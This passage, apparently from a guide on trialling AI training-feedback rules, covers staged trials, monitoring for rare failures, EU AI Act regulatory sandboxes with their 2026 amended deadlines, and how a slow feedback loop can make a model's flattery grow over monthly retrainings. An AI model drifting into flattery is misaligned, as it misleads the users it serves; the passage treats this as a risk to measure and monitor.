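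A trial can also reveal rare failures if the service is large. If the service handles a billion conversations a week, a 1% trial covers 10 million of them, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 63% chance of appearing in the first week. The developer will notice it only if its monitors check all the conversations in the trial. Expanding the trial in stages limits how many people encounter a failure before someone finds it.

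A regulatory sandbox adds supervision by a public authority. It is most relevant when the feedback rule is used to train a system that makes decisions about people, such as in hiring, education or lending, where a trial can affect someone's rights. The European Union's AI Act treats many such systems as high-risk. Under the Act's original 2024 text, a company in a regulatory sandbox stays liable for harm to others, but authorities won't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith.

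The timetable changed when an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their national sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. As of December 2026, a team's own country may therefore not have a sandbox to apply to yet. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox at EU level, with priority for start-ups and smaller companies.

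The authority can approve a plan, give guidance and document what happened, but a trial with only one round of retraining is too short to reveal a slow feedback loop, whether or not it is supervised. Even six monthly retrainings can be too few. With *e* = 0.9, flattery would have reached less than half its final level by the end of the trial, so the team should use the trial to estimate *e* and calculate the level at which flattery will settle, and keep measuring after release.
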